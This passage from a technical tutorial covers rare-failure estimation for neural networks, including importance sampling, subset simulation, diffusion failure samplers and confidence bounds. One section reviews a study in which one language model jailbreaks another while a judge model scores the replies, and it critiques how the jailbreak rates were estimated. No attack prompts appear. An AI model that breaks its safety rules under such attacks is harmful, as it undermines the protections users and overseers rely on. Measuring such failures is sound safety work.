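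If the tester had let the method fit the spread too, the proposal's standard deviation would have been about 0.22, matching the failing draws above 4. That is far below the limit of 0.71, so the estimate's variance would be infinite. Most runs would still give a good estimate, because this proposal rarely samples only the failures above about 5, which make up under 1% of the total. But occasionally a single draw with an enormous weight would make the estimate far too high.

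### Sequential importance sampling

Sequential importance sampling moves a population of latent vectors towards the failures through a series of intermediate densities, without needing a family of proposals. One common choice of density is f(z) × Φ(−s(z)/σ), where s is the failure score and σ is a smoothing width. When σ is large, the Φ factor gives nearly all vectors some weight. As σ shrinks, the density approaches the ideal proposal.

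At each stage, the tester weights every vector by the ratio of the next density to the current one and resamples the population in proportion to those weights. Resampling leaves duplicates, so the tester then moves each vector by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the next density. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) uses a conditional-sampling form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm for this walk. For a standard normal latent density, the algorithm shrinks the old vector slightly, adds enough fresh normal noise to keep the overall distribution standard normal, and accepts or rejects the result based on the change in the smoothed failure term.

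The average weight at each stage estimates the ratio between successive totals, and the product of these ratios is the failure probability. For the failure above 4, with σ set to 3, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.45 and then to the true threshold, the ratios are 0.103, 0.129, 0.111, 0.090 and 0.239, and their product is 0.0000317. No single ratio is hard to estimate. Subset simulation, covered in the next section, builds a similar chain with hard thresholds.

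The drawback is that the vectors in a population are no longer independent, because they share ancestors and a short random walk leaves them close to where they started.

### Keeping some draws broad

Recent adaptive methods focus on making the fitted proposal safer. A simple safeguard is to take a fixed share η of the draws from the latent density f(z), so that the proposal becomes (1 − η) q(z) + η f(z). The weight then never exceeds 1/η. With η = 0.1, each draw counts for at most ten failures, and the variance is never higher than that of plain sampling with a tenth of the draws.

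*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts instead from an improved cross-entropy method. The classic version discards every draw outside the worst share. The improved one uses the same smoothed failure term as sequential importance sampling, so every draw contributes to the fit, and it shrinks σ each round only as far as it can without making the weights vary too much. Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed component, which supplies all the draws at the start and fades out as σ shrinks. They also begin with 20 mixture components, and the algorithm deletes unneeded ones.

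The test of the method used a two-variable problem with four separate failure areas, 1,000 draws per round and 50 repetitions. In the rarest setting, the average estimate was 1.5% off after 3.3 rounds. Without the additions, the improved method was 3.7% off after 7.5 rounds with two components, and 58% off after 11.7 rounds with four. This older method did worse with more components, which is unexpected because there were four areas to cover.

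Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, build the proposal from a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple density through invertible steps so that the resulting density can still be computed. Several Gaussian components pass through one shared flow, and a training penalty pushes them apart so that they don't all concentrate on the same failures. A broad density supplies 30% to 50% of the early draws, falling to 5% to 15% by the end.

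Helal and Elvira tested their method on a problem with failures in four separate corners and a total failure probability of 0.0000108. With batches of 100, the typical error was 49% with two components and 2% with four. Batches of 1,000 only reduced the two-component error to 38%. In a 40-variable problem with a failure probability of 0.0000046, the typical error was 12%. Based on their stated settings, this took about 72,000 evaluations, while plain sampling would need roughly 15 million for the same precision. The method needs a continuous failure score, but not its gradient.

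### Letting a surrogate choose the samples

If generating and checking one image is slow, even a few thousand evaluations may be too many. A surrogate model is a fast statistical model that predicts the outcome from the inputs. The tester fits it to the evaluations made so far and uses its predictions to choose the next ones.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, did this for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the failure probability at every point and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round picks the point where the surrogate is most uncertain, a point on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and a random point from the predicted failure area. All three choices favour inputs that are likely in operation,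 though for the first two this preference fades over time.

Moss and colleagues tested a runway-detection network on images that a flight simulator generated from two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed if it missed the runway. Their method found 571 failures in 999 evaluations, where plain sampling would have found about six. To estimate the failure probability, they applied the surrogate to a grid of 250,000 points and weighted each point by its assumed operational likelihood. The estimate was 0.0058, almost a hundred times lower than the failure rate among the 999 evaluations, and it had settled after just over 400 of them.

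The weights in that sum are exact, but the failures are the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate misplaces the boundary, the estimate will be wrong, and more grid points won't help. On a test problem with a known answer and 90 evaluations, the estimate was 3.6% off with all three rules, 4.4% off with the exploration rule alone, and 94% off with the boundary rule alone. Moss and colleagues also stress that the 0.0058 depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances. The grid also limits the method, because with 500 points per variable, 16 latent variables would need about 10⁴³ points.

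Renganathan and Booth try to remove the surrogate's error. They split the failure probability into the surrogate's failure probability and a weighted average of the cases where the surrogate and the real system disagree. They can compute the first part from a huge number of fast surrogate predictions. They build the proposal from the same evaluations as the surrogate, but draw a slowly shrinking share of samples from the original input density. For a shaft under bending and torsion, with five input variables and a failure probability of 0.0000047, the estimate was accurate after fewer than 100 evaluations. Plain sampling would need about 21 million evaluations for a 10% error.

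The correction can miss errors in the surrogate because Renganathan and Booth's Gaussian process has no noise term. It reproduces every value it was fitted to, so the disagreement at those points is always zero, and only evaluations made after the last fit can reveal an error. Renganathan and Booth state that the sum is unbiased, but this holds only if the evaluations in the correction are independent of the surrogate. A tester should therefore reserve some fresh draws for the correction. The method was tested on two to five variables, and Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that both the Gaussian process and their way of building the proposal scale poorly to more variables.

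### An experiment in latent space

Kruse and colleagues compared importance sampling methods in a latent space with the same methods applied directly to the outcomes. They used three simulators: a small robot with noisy steering, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 whose automatic system pulls it out of a dive. For each, they trained a normalizing flow on 100,000 to a million simulated runs. Because the flow is invertible, they could map outcomes to latent vectors and back, which a VAE decoder does not allow.

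They counted a draw as a failure if it fell inside an ellipsoid in latent space, rather than running the simulator on it. To build an ellipsoid, they took a set of points that represented failures, such as F-16 states with a steep pitch or a low altitude, mapped them into latent space, and computed the smallest ellipsoid that contained them. The reference probabilities came from at least a million separate simulated runs. The table gives the average error against the reference and its standard deviation across repeated runs, in percentage points.

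| Simulator | Reference probability | Latent, cross-entropy | Latent, sequential | Direct, cross-entropy | Direct, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 3 variables | 0.0072 | +48.0 ± 7.5 | +47.9 ± 11.8 | −53.9 ± 27.2 | +5.8 ± 14.7 |
| Racing car, 8 variables | 0.0062 | −4.0 ± 1.1 | −3.6 ± 3.2 | −1.0 ± 66.1 | +6.0 ± 28.0 |
| F-16, 12 variables | 0.0043 | −61.5 ± 0.1 | −61.4 ± 0.3 | −100.0 ± 0.0 | −99.9 ± 0.3 |

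Sampling in latent space made the estimates far more repeatable in most cases. In the racing car problem, direct cross-entropy was nearly right on average, but a single run could easily be wrong by two-thirds. The latent samples also covered more of the real failures, and on the F-16 the direct methods found almost none.

An estimate can be repeatable and still wrong. The latent cross-entropy estimate for the F-16 varied by only 0.1 points across 20 runs, but it was lower than the reference value by a factor of 2.6. A tester who judged the estimate by its spread would be too confident in it. Kruse and colleagues don't explain this error. They suggest that drawing ellipsoids inside the failure set, instead of around it, might give less conservative estimates, but the F-16 estimate is already too low.

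These events were not very rare. Counting failures among the simulated runs used to train each flow would have given a relative error of 1.5% to 4%, so the experiment is better evidence about how latent space helps a proposal find failures than about saving simulator time. A tester with an image generator can avoid the ellipsoid approximation by running the classifier on every generated image.

### Weight collapse in high dimensions

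All these experiments used 40 variables or fewer. A proposal that looks harmless in one variable can be ruinous in hundreds.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of draws divided by the second moment of the importance weights. Suppose the tester widens the standard normal to a standard deviation σ of 1.2 in every latent variable. For one variable, the second moment is σ²/√(2σ² − 1), or 1.050, which reduces the effective sample size by about 5%. The variables are independent, so the second moment for all of them together is the product of their individual second moments.

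| Latent variables | Second moment of the weights | Typical weight (average is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 134 | 0.023 |
| 512 | about 80 billion | 0.000000004 |

With 100 variables, 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 75. With 512, the latent size of the image generator StyleGAN, nearly every weight is negligible, a problem called weight collapse. The weights' expected value of 1 then depends on draws so rare that the tester will never see one.

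A standard normal vector with 512 variables almost always has a length close to √512, or 22.6, give or take about 0.7. Vectors from the widened proposal have lengths near 27, so the two distributions barely overlap. Gao and Karniadakis note that normal proposals in the cross-entropy method become numerically unstable in high dimensions for this reason. They use a mixture that models a vector's length and direction separately, so the fitted proposal can keep the length about right.

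Collapse is avoidable, because the damage comes from changing variables that don't affect the failure. If the network fails when one variable out of 100 exceeds 4, shifting only that variable still takes 450 draws. If the tester also widens the other 99 to a standard deviation of 1.2, the number rises to about 70,000. Widening 511 other variables instead of 99 raises it above 40 trillion, far more than the 3.2 million draws that plain sampling needs.

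Fitting a proposal to data shifts even the irrelevant variables, because an average over n failing vectors is off by about 1/√n in each variable. Shifting a normal proposal by a vector of length L multiplies the second moment by exp(L²), and these errors make L² about d/n, where d is the number of variables. With 512 variables, the factor is about 170 for 100 effective failures and 1.7 for 1,000. For a 16-variable decoder with 100 failures, it is 1.2.

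The second moment can exaggerate the problem because extremely rare weights contribute so much to it. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis (2018) proved a sharper result. If the logarithm of the density ratio stays close to its average, importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target density. The estimate is accurate with somewhat more draws than this and unreliable with far fewer. For the widened proposal, with the whole latent density as the target, exp(D) is about 19 draws in 100 dimensions and 3.7 million in 512.

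For a failure probability, the target is the ideal proposal q\*, and D is what the cross-entropy method minimizes. Under plain sampling, q\* is 1/P times the latent density at every failing vector, so D is ln(1/P) and the required number of draws is 1/P. In the example this is about 31,600 draws, enough to expect one failure. With the normal proposal centred at 4, it is about 4 draws. A 10% error takes roughly a hundred times as many draws in both cases, consistent with the earlier figures of 3.2 million and 450. If the tester shifts the right variable to 4 but also widens 511 others, a meaningful estimate takes about 15 million draws, some 500 times as many as with plain sampling.

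## How does subset simulation reach failures too rare to sample directly?

Subset simulation starts from plain latent draws, keeps the ones closest to failure, explores around them and repeats. Each round has a moderate probability of reaching the next level closer to failure, and the product of these probabilities is the failure probability. The method uses no weights, whereas in importance sampling even a slightly wrong proposal makes the weights collapse in hundreds of dimensions. Structural engineers use the name subset simulation, while statisticians call the same idea multilevel splitting.

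### Six levels of one in ten

Let s(z) be the failure score, which falls to zero at the point of failure, and choose thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > Lₖ = 0. A vector that passes a lower threshold has also passed all the higher ones, so the failure probability is exactly

Subset simulation writes a small failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, each of which takes fewer samples to estimate. If s is a score that is at or below zero when the model fails, and L₁ > L₂ > … > Lₖ₋₁ > 0 are intermediate thresholds, then:

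P(s ≤ 0) = P(s ≤ L₁) × P(s ≤ L₂ | s ≤ L₁) × … × P(s ≤ 0 | s ≤ Lₖ₋₁).

Six conditional probabilities of 0.1 multiply to one in a million. Suppose a network fails when one standard normal latent variable exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. One draw in ten exceeds 1.28, and one in ten of those exceeds 2.33. The same ratio gives the remaining levels of 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.

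If each level uses N independent vectors, the estimate of a factor of 0.1 has a relative variance of 9/N. Over six levels, the variances add up to about 54/N, so a 10% error requires N = 5,400, or 32,400 vectors in all, while plain sampling requires 100 million. However, the vectors after the first level come from a Markov chain, and every move requires a run of the generator and the network. With 20 moves per vector, the total is 5,400 + 5 × 5,400 × 20 = 545,400 runs.

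| Failure probability | Levels | Vectors per level | Network runs, subset simulation | Network runs, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1,800 | 37,800 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 3,600 | 219,600 | 999,900 |
| 0.000001 | 6 | 5,400 | 545,400 | 100 million |
| 0.000000001 | 9 | 8,100 | 1.3 million | 100 billion |

The table assumes that 20 moves make the vectors practically independent, which is often optimistic. In region C of the sign example, where the failure probability is 0.01, plain sampling is better. In region A, where it is 0.0001, subset simulation is better only if the chain needs fewer than about 90 moves to reach that independence.

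### The algorithm

The tester can't choose good thresholds in advance, so the usual version sets them from the samples.

1. Draw N vectors from the latent density, run the generator and the network on each, and compute the failure scores.
2. Sort the vectors by score and set the threshold at the score that the lowest tenth reach. If that score is below zero, use zero instead.
3. Record the fraction of vectors at or below the threshold, and discard the rest.
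4. Copy survivors at random until there are N vectors again.
5. Move each copy several times with a Markov chain that refuses any move to a score above the threshold.
6. Return to step 2 with the new population. When the threshold is zero, stop and multiply the recorded fractions.

The fraction is 0.1 at every level except the last, where it can be larger. The vectors left at the end are failures, drawn approximately in proportion to the latent density, so the tester also gets examples to inspect.

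### Moving through normal latent space

The chain in step 5 has to spread the copies out without distorting the distribution, which is the latent density restricted to scores below the threshold. For a standard normal latent density, the proposed move is the one from sequential importance sampling, written out as

z′ = (z + hξ) / √(1 + h²),

where ξ is a fresh standard normal vector and h is the step size. The chain accepts z′ if its score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise stays at z.

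If z is standard normal, each variable of z + hξ has variance 1 + h², and the division brings it back to 1. The move is also reversible. If the starting point is drawn from the normal distribution, a step from z to z′ is as likely as one from z′ to z. The acceptance rule therefore needs only the score, not a ratio of densities.

The shrinking step lets the chain work in many dimensions. An ordinary random walk proposes z + hξ, which tends to lengthen the vector. With 512 latent variables and h = 0.2, the squared length grows by about 20 on average, and a chain that corrects for this growth would reject about 98% of its moves before running the network. The shrinking step instead proposes z′ = 0.981z + 0.196ξ, whose length stays near 22.6. It updates variables that don't affect the failure without causing rejections, whereas in importance sampling each of these variables can make the weights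 more uneven.

The chain is still slow when failures are rare. In the example, once the threshold has reached 4.26, a step size of 0.2 gives an acceptance rate of about two-thirds. A step size of 1 would reduce the chain's dependence on its starting point much faster, but the chain would accept only about one move in 15. Small steps are also slow, because after 20 accepted moves with a step size of 0.2, a variable that does not affect the failure still has a correlation of 0.68 with its starting value.

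### Staying inside one region

To estimate a region's conditional failure probability, the tester draws the first population inside the region and makes the chain also reject any move that leaves it. Checking whether a vector lies in a box doesn't require running the network, so these rejections take almost no compute, but if too many moves are rejected, the copies stay where they started.

When the region is a box, the tester can more neatly run the chain on an unrestricted standard normal vector u and apply the inverse normal formula to each variable, with Φ(u) in place of the uniform number U. Every u gives a z inside the box, so the chain can't leave it. With a class-conditional generator, the tester keeps the label fixed throughout the run to estimate the failure probability for one combination of region and class.

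### How the method came to neural networks

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the splitting idea in 1951 for particle transmission, and Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation to structural reliability in 2001. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks. Its main addition was a chosen minimum for the running product. If a network never fails, the thresholds keep approaching zero indefinitely, so the algorithm stops and reports zero once the product drops below this minimum.

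The algorithm was first tested on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network and shown that 172 of them could be violated. Using 10,000 vectors per level and 1,000 moves per vector, the algorithm found a violation for all 172 and reported a probability of zero for the other 328, in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and found no violations for the eight properties where they were rarest. It could therefore confirm the size of the estimates only for the more common failures, and no other method could measure the rare ones. Keeping a quarter or half of the vectors at each level, instead of a tenth, biased the estimates, but using more moves reduced the bias.

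Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, discard only the worst vector at each step and replace it with a moved copy of another. If the replacements are independent, the number of steps before the population reaches failure has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/P), where N is the number of vectors and P is the failure probability. The step count can therefore be used to test whether P is below a chosen threshold. With two vectors, 64 steps without reaching failure support a claim that P is below 10⁻¹⁰ at 99% confidence. At the 50 moves per step that they give as typical, this takes 3,200 network runs, whereas plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a failure to support the same claim.

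Two vectors are enough for a test but too few for a useful estimate. Each step halves the running estimate, so at a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰ a typical run would take 46 steps and report about 10⁻¹⁴. On 225 cases from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the test also certified nine that a formal verifier had not, and Tit and colleagues count these as errors. They attribute the errors to failures rarer than their limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. A chain that couldn't reach more common failures would produce the same nine errors, and the agreement of ten repeated runs doesn't rule this out.

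Two years later, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023), from the same group, replaced the blind moves with ones that use the gradient of the failure score to push each vector towards failure. An acceptance rule corrects for the push. The method also replaces the hard thresholds with smooth ones. On a digit classifier with a reference probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 moves per level to approach the reference, and with fewer moves its estimates were far too low. The guided method needed ten moves per level, and its estimates varied much less between runs. On ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, the older method returned zero at every setting, although the reference was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

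The reference values come from large runs of the guided method itself, so comparing against them can't reveal an error that all its runs share. On a linear problem with a known answer, the guided method was clearly better at a failure probability of 10⁻¹², but at 10⁻⁶ its advantage was small and disappeared with more network runs. For a latent region, the tester would have to compute the gradient through the generator as well as the classifier, which rules out generators available only as a black box.

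None of these experiments sampled the latent space of a generator. The image tests added random noise to one image and measured how often the classifier's answer changed, and the collision test drew inputs uniformly from a box. Tit and colleagues start from a standard normal vector, but they turn it into pixel noise with a fixed formula. Replacing that formula with a generator would leave the algorithm unchanged, but the estimated probabilities would not apply to the generator's latent space. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶ under faint pixel noise is no evidence about how the classifier handles dark or faded signs.

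### Learning the failure score

The gap between class scores is a natural failure score for an image classifier, but many other systems have no obvious one. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score from labelled examples. An encoder turns each input into a vector, called an embedding, so that failures and normal cases lie apart. A simple geometric function, which they call a ruler, measures how close an embedding is to the failures, and subset simulation uses that value as the score.

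Wang and colleagues first perturbed images of handwritten digits. A million plain samples per image gave an average failure probability of 0.00403 over 100 test images. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, with an average error per image of 0.000011 to 0.000015. Conventional subset simulation gave 0.0096, and Wang and colleagues report that their error is 400 to 500 times smaller.

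That figure overstates the new method's advantage. Wang and colleagues trace the conventional method's overestimate to a badly set failure threshold taken from earlier work, so the comparison reflects that threshold rather than a limit of subset simulation. Failures were also common enough to sample directly. At a failure probability of 0.004, plain sampling reaches a 10% error with about 25,000 runs, while the new method used between 660,000 and 715,000 per image. The new method's estimates also agree suspiciously closely with the million-sample reference. If every image had a failure probability near 0.004, the reference's own average error would be about 0.00005, four times the reported difference. Either a few images account for nearly all the failures, or the estimates and the reference share samples.

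The second experiment concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. One language model attacked another, a third judged the replies, and the score came from the judge's internal activations. With the best scoring method, the estimates differed by 2.6% on average from the reference probabilities, which were as low as about one in 10,000.

But nobody observed jailbreaks at that rate. The reference is a jailbreak rate of 5% to 25% among attack conversations, made rare by multiplying it by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in 1,000. The measured rates also have an average uncertainty of ±27.9%, so a 2.6% difference is too small to separate a good estimate from a fairly poor one.

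The correction step has a further problem. The ruler's failure region doesn't match the true jailbreaks exactly, so Wang and colleagues multiply the estimate by precision divided by recall. Precision is the share of cases in the region that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that fall in the region. This ratio equals the number of jailbreaks divided by the number of cases in the region, so the correction puts the measured jailbreak rate back into the estimate. When they applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the estimate was about 42% too low. Recomputing the correction on the new attacks cut the error to 2.9%.

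The experiments are more convincing as a warning about bad scores. The most accurate score on the digits measured position along a line through the embeddings, perpendicular to the direction that joins normal cases to failures. On jailbreaks, the same kind of score was the worst of six, with an average error of about 4,000%. Another score that had done well on the digits stayed about 30% off as the sample grew from 20,000 to 500,000, because extra samples reduce the noise in an estimate but not the bias from the score.

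Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for runs that stop early. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. The bound doesn't limit underestimates, which are the dangerous errors for a safety claim.

### Lost ancestors and lost failures

As in sequential importance sampling, the vectors in a population share ancestors, so the error is larger than the formula for independent vectors gives. In a run with 1,000 vectors per level and six levels that each keep one vector in ten, the final 100 failures would descend from only about 27 of the original draws, even if survival did not depend on ancestry. In practice, vectors with a common ancestor tend to survive together, so the number is lower.

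If the chain makes too few moves, the estimate is usually too low. The average over many runs can still be correct, because a few runs give estimates that are far too high. The tester should therefore keep doubling the number of moves until the estimate stops changing, and judge the error from the spread of estimates across complete repeated runs.

Repeating the run doesn't protect against failures that the population never reaches. Suppose the network has the gradual failure beyond 4.75, with a probability of one in a million, and also fails everywhere in a small isolated patch of latent space with a probability of 0.0001. The score stays high up to the edge of the patch. In 90% of runs, none of the first 1,000 draws lands in the patch, so the population moves towards the gradual failure and the estimate is about one in a million, a hundred times too low. In most of the other runs, exactly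 one draw lands in the patch. Its copies take over the population within three levels, and the estimate is about 0.001, ten times too high. The estimate is right on average, but no single run is close. Ten runs would all miss the patch 37% of the time, and their estimates would agree closely.

The algorithm can also lose a failure when the first population includes vectors on the way to it. If the score starts to fall only near the failure, those vectors may rank outside the lowest tenth at an early level, and step 3 discards them. Tit and colleagues proved in 2021 that their step count approaches its ideal distribution as the number of moves grows, provided the chain can reach everywhere. That result doesn't limit what a run with a fixed number of moves has missed. The next section covers guarantees that do.

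Running subset simulation separately in each region helps the first population reach places that a single run over the whole space could easily miss. If the patch lies entirely inside region D, which has a mass of 0.01, it fills 1% of D. A first population of 1,000 draws from D would hit the patch about ten times, and the chance of missing it would be about 0.004%.

### Diffusion models trained to produce failures

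A generative model can also learn to produce failures directly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulates a self-driving car crossing an intersection while a noisy sensor tracks one other vehicle. A diffusion model generates the sensor errors for a whole crossing, which consist of 23 observations of four numbers each. Training resembles subset simulation because each round keeps the 10% of crossings that came closest to a collision and trains the model on them.

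To check the result, they ran plain sampling for three weeks of computer time. The table compares the true crash rate with the share of the diffusion model's samples that crashed, for each direction the other vehicle can come from.

| Other vehicle from | Crash rate, plain sampling | Crash share, diffusion samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00000145 | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| West | 0.0000217 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
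| East | 0.0000925 | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | 0.000757 | 0.5% | 0.90 |

The crash share is highest in the scenario where crashes are rarest and lowest in the one where they are most common. It measures how well the model learned to target crashes, and treating it as a failure probability would give an answer wrong by a factor of about 147,000 in the south scenario.

Coverage measures how much of the variety among the true crashes the model reproduces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's coverage was only 0.43 in the west scenario, but it was higher than the cross-entropy method's in the three scenarios where both produced crashes. In the south scenario, the cross-entropy method found no crashes.

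Even a perfect failure sampler would not give the failure probability from its samples alone, because they don't show how many passing draws occur between failures. Such a sampler would be the ideal proposal for importance sampling, where a single weight gives the failure probability, but computing that weight requires the sampler's density. A diffusion model has no simple formula for the density of its final output. It does have one for the whole sequence of denoising steps, so a tester could in principle compute importance weights for complete sequences. The estimate would still be too low if the model missed some of the failures.

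For now, the diffusion model's samples are more useful for checking subset simulation. If the diffusion model produces a kind of failure that is missing from the final population, the run has missed part of the failure probability, and the tester should repeat it with more vectors or inside a region around those failures.

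## When can a confidence bound on a rare-event estimate be trusted?

Suppose a network fails whenever one standard normal latent variable z is above 4 or below −4. Each tail has probability 0.0000317, so the failure probability is 0.0000633. A tester who has found only the upper failures uses importance sampling, drawing from a normal distribution centred at 4. With 450 draws, the estimate is about 0.0000317 with a standard error of 10%. With 45,000 draws, the standard error falls to 1%, but the estimate is still about half the true value.

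The estimator is still unbiased, but only because its average over all possible runs includes runs that a tester will almost certainly never see. A draw from this proposal falls below −4 with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and such draws have an average weight of about 50 billion. A single draw with that weight among 450 would push the estimate above 100 million, even though the true probability can't exceed 1.

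### What the standard error assumes

The usual upper limit for a weighted estimate P̂ is the normal approximation. At 95% confidence it is

P̂ + 1.645 × s/√N,

where s is the sample standard deviation of the weighted draws, with passing draws counted as zero. This limit relies on the central limit theorem, so N has to be large enough for the average to be roughly normal, and s has to be close to the true standard deviation. In the example, s is about 0.00007 and the true standard deviation is about 2,100.

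Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. In their setting, failures lie above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. The true relative error grows exponentially with γ. Unless the number of draws also grows exponentially, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper tail alone, and the measured error shows little sign of the problem.

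An estimate can be accurate even when its true variance is huge. If the second group of failures lay below −8 instead of −4 (k = 2 in the theorem), the true variance would imply that a 10% error takes 28 trillion draws. But 450 draws would be enough, because the missed failures have a probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The accuracy depends on how much failure probability the run has missed, which neither variance measures.

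A proposal can also miss the most likely failures on the side it covers. If the network fails only above 4 and the proposal is centred at 8, a typical run of 1,000 draws contains nothing below about 4.8. The estimate is around 0.000002, about one-sixteenth of the true value. One draw contributes most of the estimate, so the standard error is over 80% of it, which would make a careful tester suspicious. Even with such a large standard error, the 95% upper limit is above the true value in only about a quarter of runs.

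Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe what happens when importance sampling uses too few draws from a poor proposal. Either the sample contains no failures, or the estimate converges to the probability of a smaller event inside the failure event.

In practice, an estimate can be far too low even when its reported error is small. On a two-variable problem with two groups of failures, Arief, Huang and their co-authors fitted a single normal proposal by the cross-entropy method. It found only one group, and the estimates were about 50% too low with a reported error below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low on the same problem. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a version of the method without its constraints returned zero on two of three test problems.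 On the third, it returned 0.0000039, about a thousand times too low, since the other methods agreed on about 0.004. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for that estimate was only 0.115.

### Bounds for capped weights

The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted draws, because a weighted failure counts as some number other than 1. Two other bounds do apply, provided that no weighted draw can exceed a known maximum M. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − α,

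P ≤ P̂ + M √(ln(1/α)/(2N)).

It uses no information about the spread of the draws, so it is very loose for rare failures. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample standard deviation:

P ≤ P̂ + s √(2 ln(2/α)/N) + 7M ln(2/α)/(3(N − 1)).

The last term pays for the possibility that s is too small because the sample contains no large weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, adapt this bound to importance sampling. (Their theorem as printed has the last term under the square root, but the proof ends with the formula above.)

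For the proposal centred at 4, the weight exp(8 − 4z) has no maximum. The mixed proposal from the section on importance sampling fixes this by taking 10% of its draws from the latent density, which caps every weight at 10. A missed failure below −4 then has a weight of 10 instead of billions.

With 10,000 draws from this mixture, about 97% of runs contain no draw below −4. The table gives the 95% upper confidence limits the tester would then calculate. The last two rows use the zero-failure bound on plain draws.

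| Method | Upper limit (true value 0.0000633) |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.000033 |
| Hoeffding | 0.12 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0086 |
| Split bound, explained below | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 plain draws, no failures | 0.0003 |

The normal limit falls below the true failure probability in about 97% of runs, although its nominal error rate is 5%. The other limits are valid, but plain sampling gives a much tighter one than the rest. With a cap of 10, the empirical Bernstein bound can't go below about 86/N, whereas a plain sample with no failures gives a limit of 3/N.

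Dietrich and colleagues got a better result on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a height range. They drew a million starting states, 15% from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary one, so the cap was only 1.18. At 99.9999% confidence, their bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true probability was about 0.0137. The gain was small, and the failure wasn't rare. The region they aimed at did not contain all the failures, but the bound was still valid because the ordinary draws covered the rest.

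### Separating known failures from unknown ones

Tight and valid limits are easier to get if the tester bounds the two kinds of failure separately. Let K be a set that contains the failures already found, such as z > 3 in the example. Then

P = P(failure inside K) + P(failure outside K).

The tester estimates the first part by importance sampling and computes an upper limit u₁ that is wrong with probability at most α₁. For the second part, the tester makes N plain draws from the latent density. If none of them fails outside K, the zero-failure bound gives 1 − α₂^(1/N). By the union bound, the total is at most

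u₁ + 1 − α₂^(1/N)

with confidence 1 − α₁ − α₂. If some draws do fail outside K, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces the zero-failure bound. The tester must fix K before making the plain draws, for the same reason that a region drawn around failures needs fresh samples.

Splitting helps with the first part because the weights inside K are small. For z > 3, the weight exp(8 − 4z) never exceeds 0.018, so the empirical Bernstein bound works without mixing. With 10,000 draws and α₁ = 0.025, it limits the probability of the known failures to 0.000052. Failures below z = 3 can't invalidate this bound because it covers only K.

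For the second part, the tester needs about 77,500 plain draws without a failure outside K to bring the total limit down to 0.0001. In the example, a run of that size would reveal the lower failures 91% of the time. If the lower failures did not exist, the run would pass, but about 63,000 plain draws with two failures would have supported the same limit.

No proposal distribution can guarantee finding a rare failure in fewer draws than plain sampling unless the tester knows more about the network. Suppose the latent space is divided into a million patches of equal probability mass, and the network fails on exactly one of them with no warning sign nearby. Any proposal's probabilities for the patches add up to 1, so at least one patch has a probability of one in a million or less. If the failures are in that patch, the tester needs at least about 3 million independent draws for a 95% chance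 of hitting it. Plain sampling needs about 3 million draws whichever patch contains the failures, so it is the best choice when they could be anywhere. Importance sampling saves draws only on failures that the tester can aim at.

Supporting a claim that region A has no unknown failures with a conditional probability above 0.00001 also takes about 300,000 clean draws from A, however well the tester has measured the known failures. If the tester makes such claims for many regions together, the allowed error has to cover all the claims, as with the joint bounds for plain samples.

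It seems best to report the two parts separately, as in "The known failures have a probability of 0.000032, give or take 10%, and any others have at most 0.00005." This is more useful than their sum because a reader can see which part was measured and which was inferred from an absence of failures.

### Bounding the failure set from outside

The patch argument assumes that a passing draw gives no information about nearby points. If the tester can assume that it does, each pass rules out failure at more than one point.

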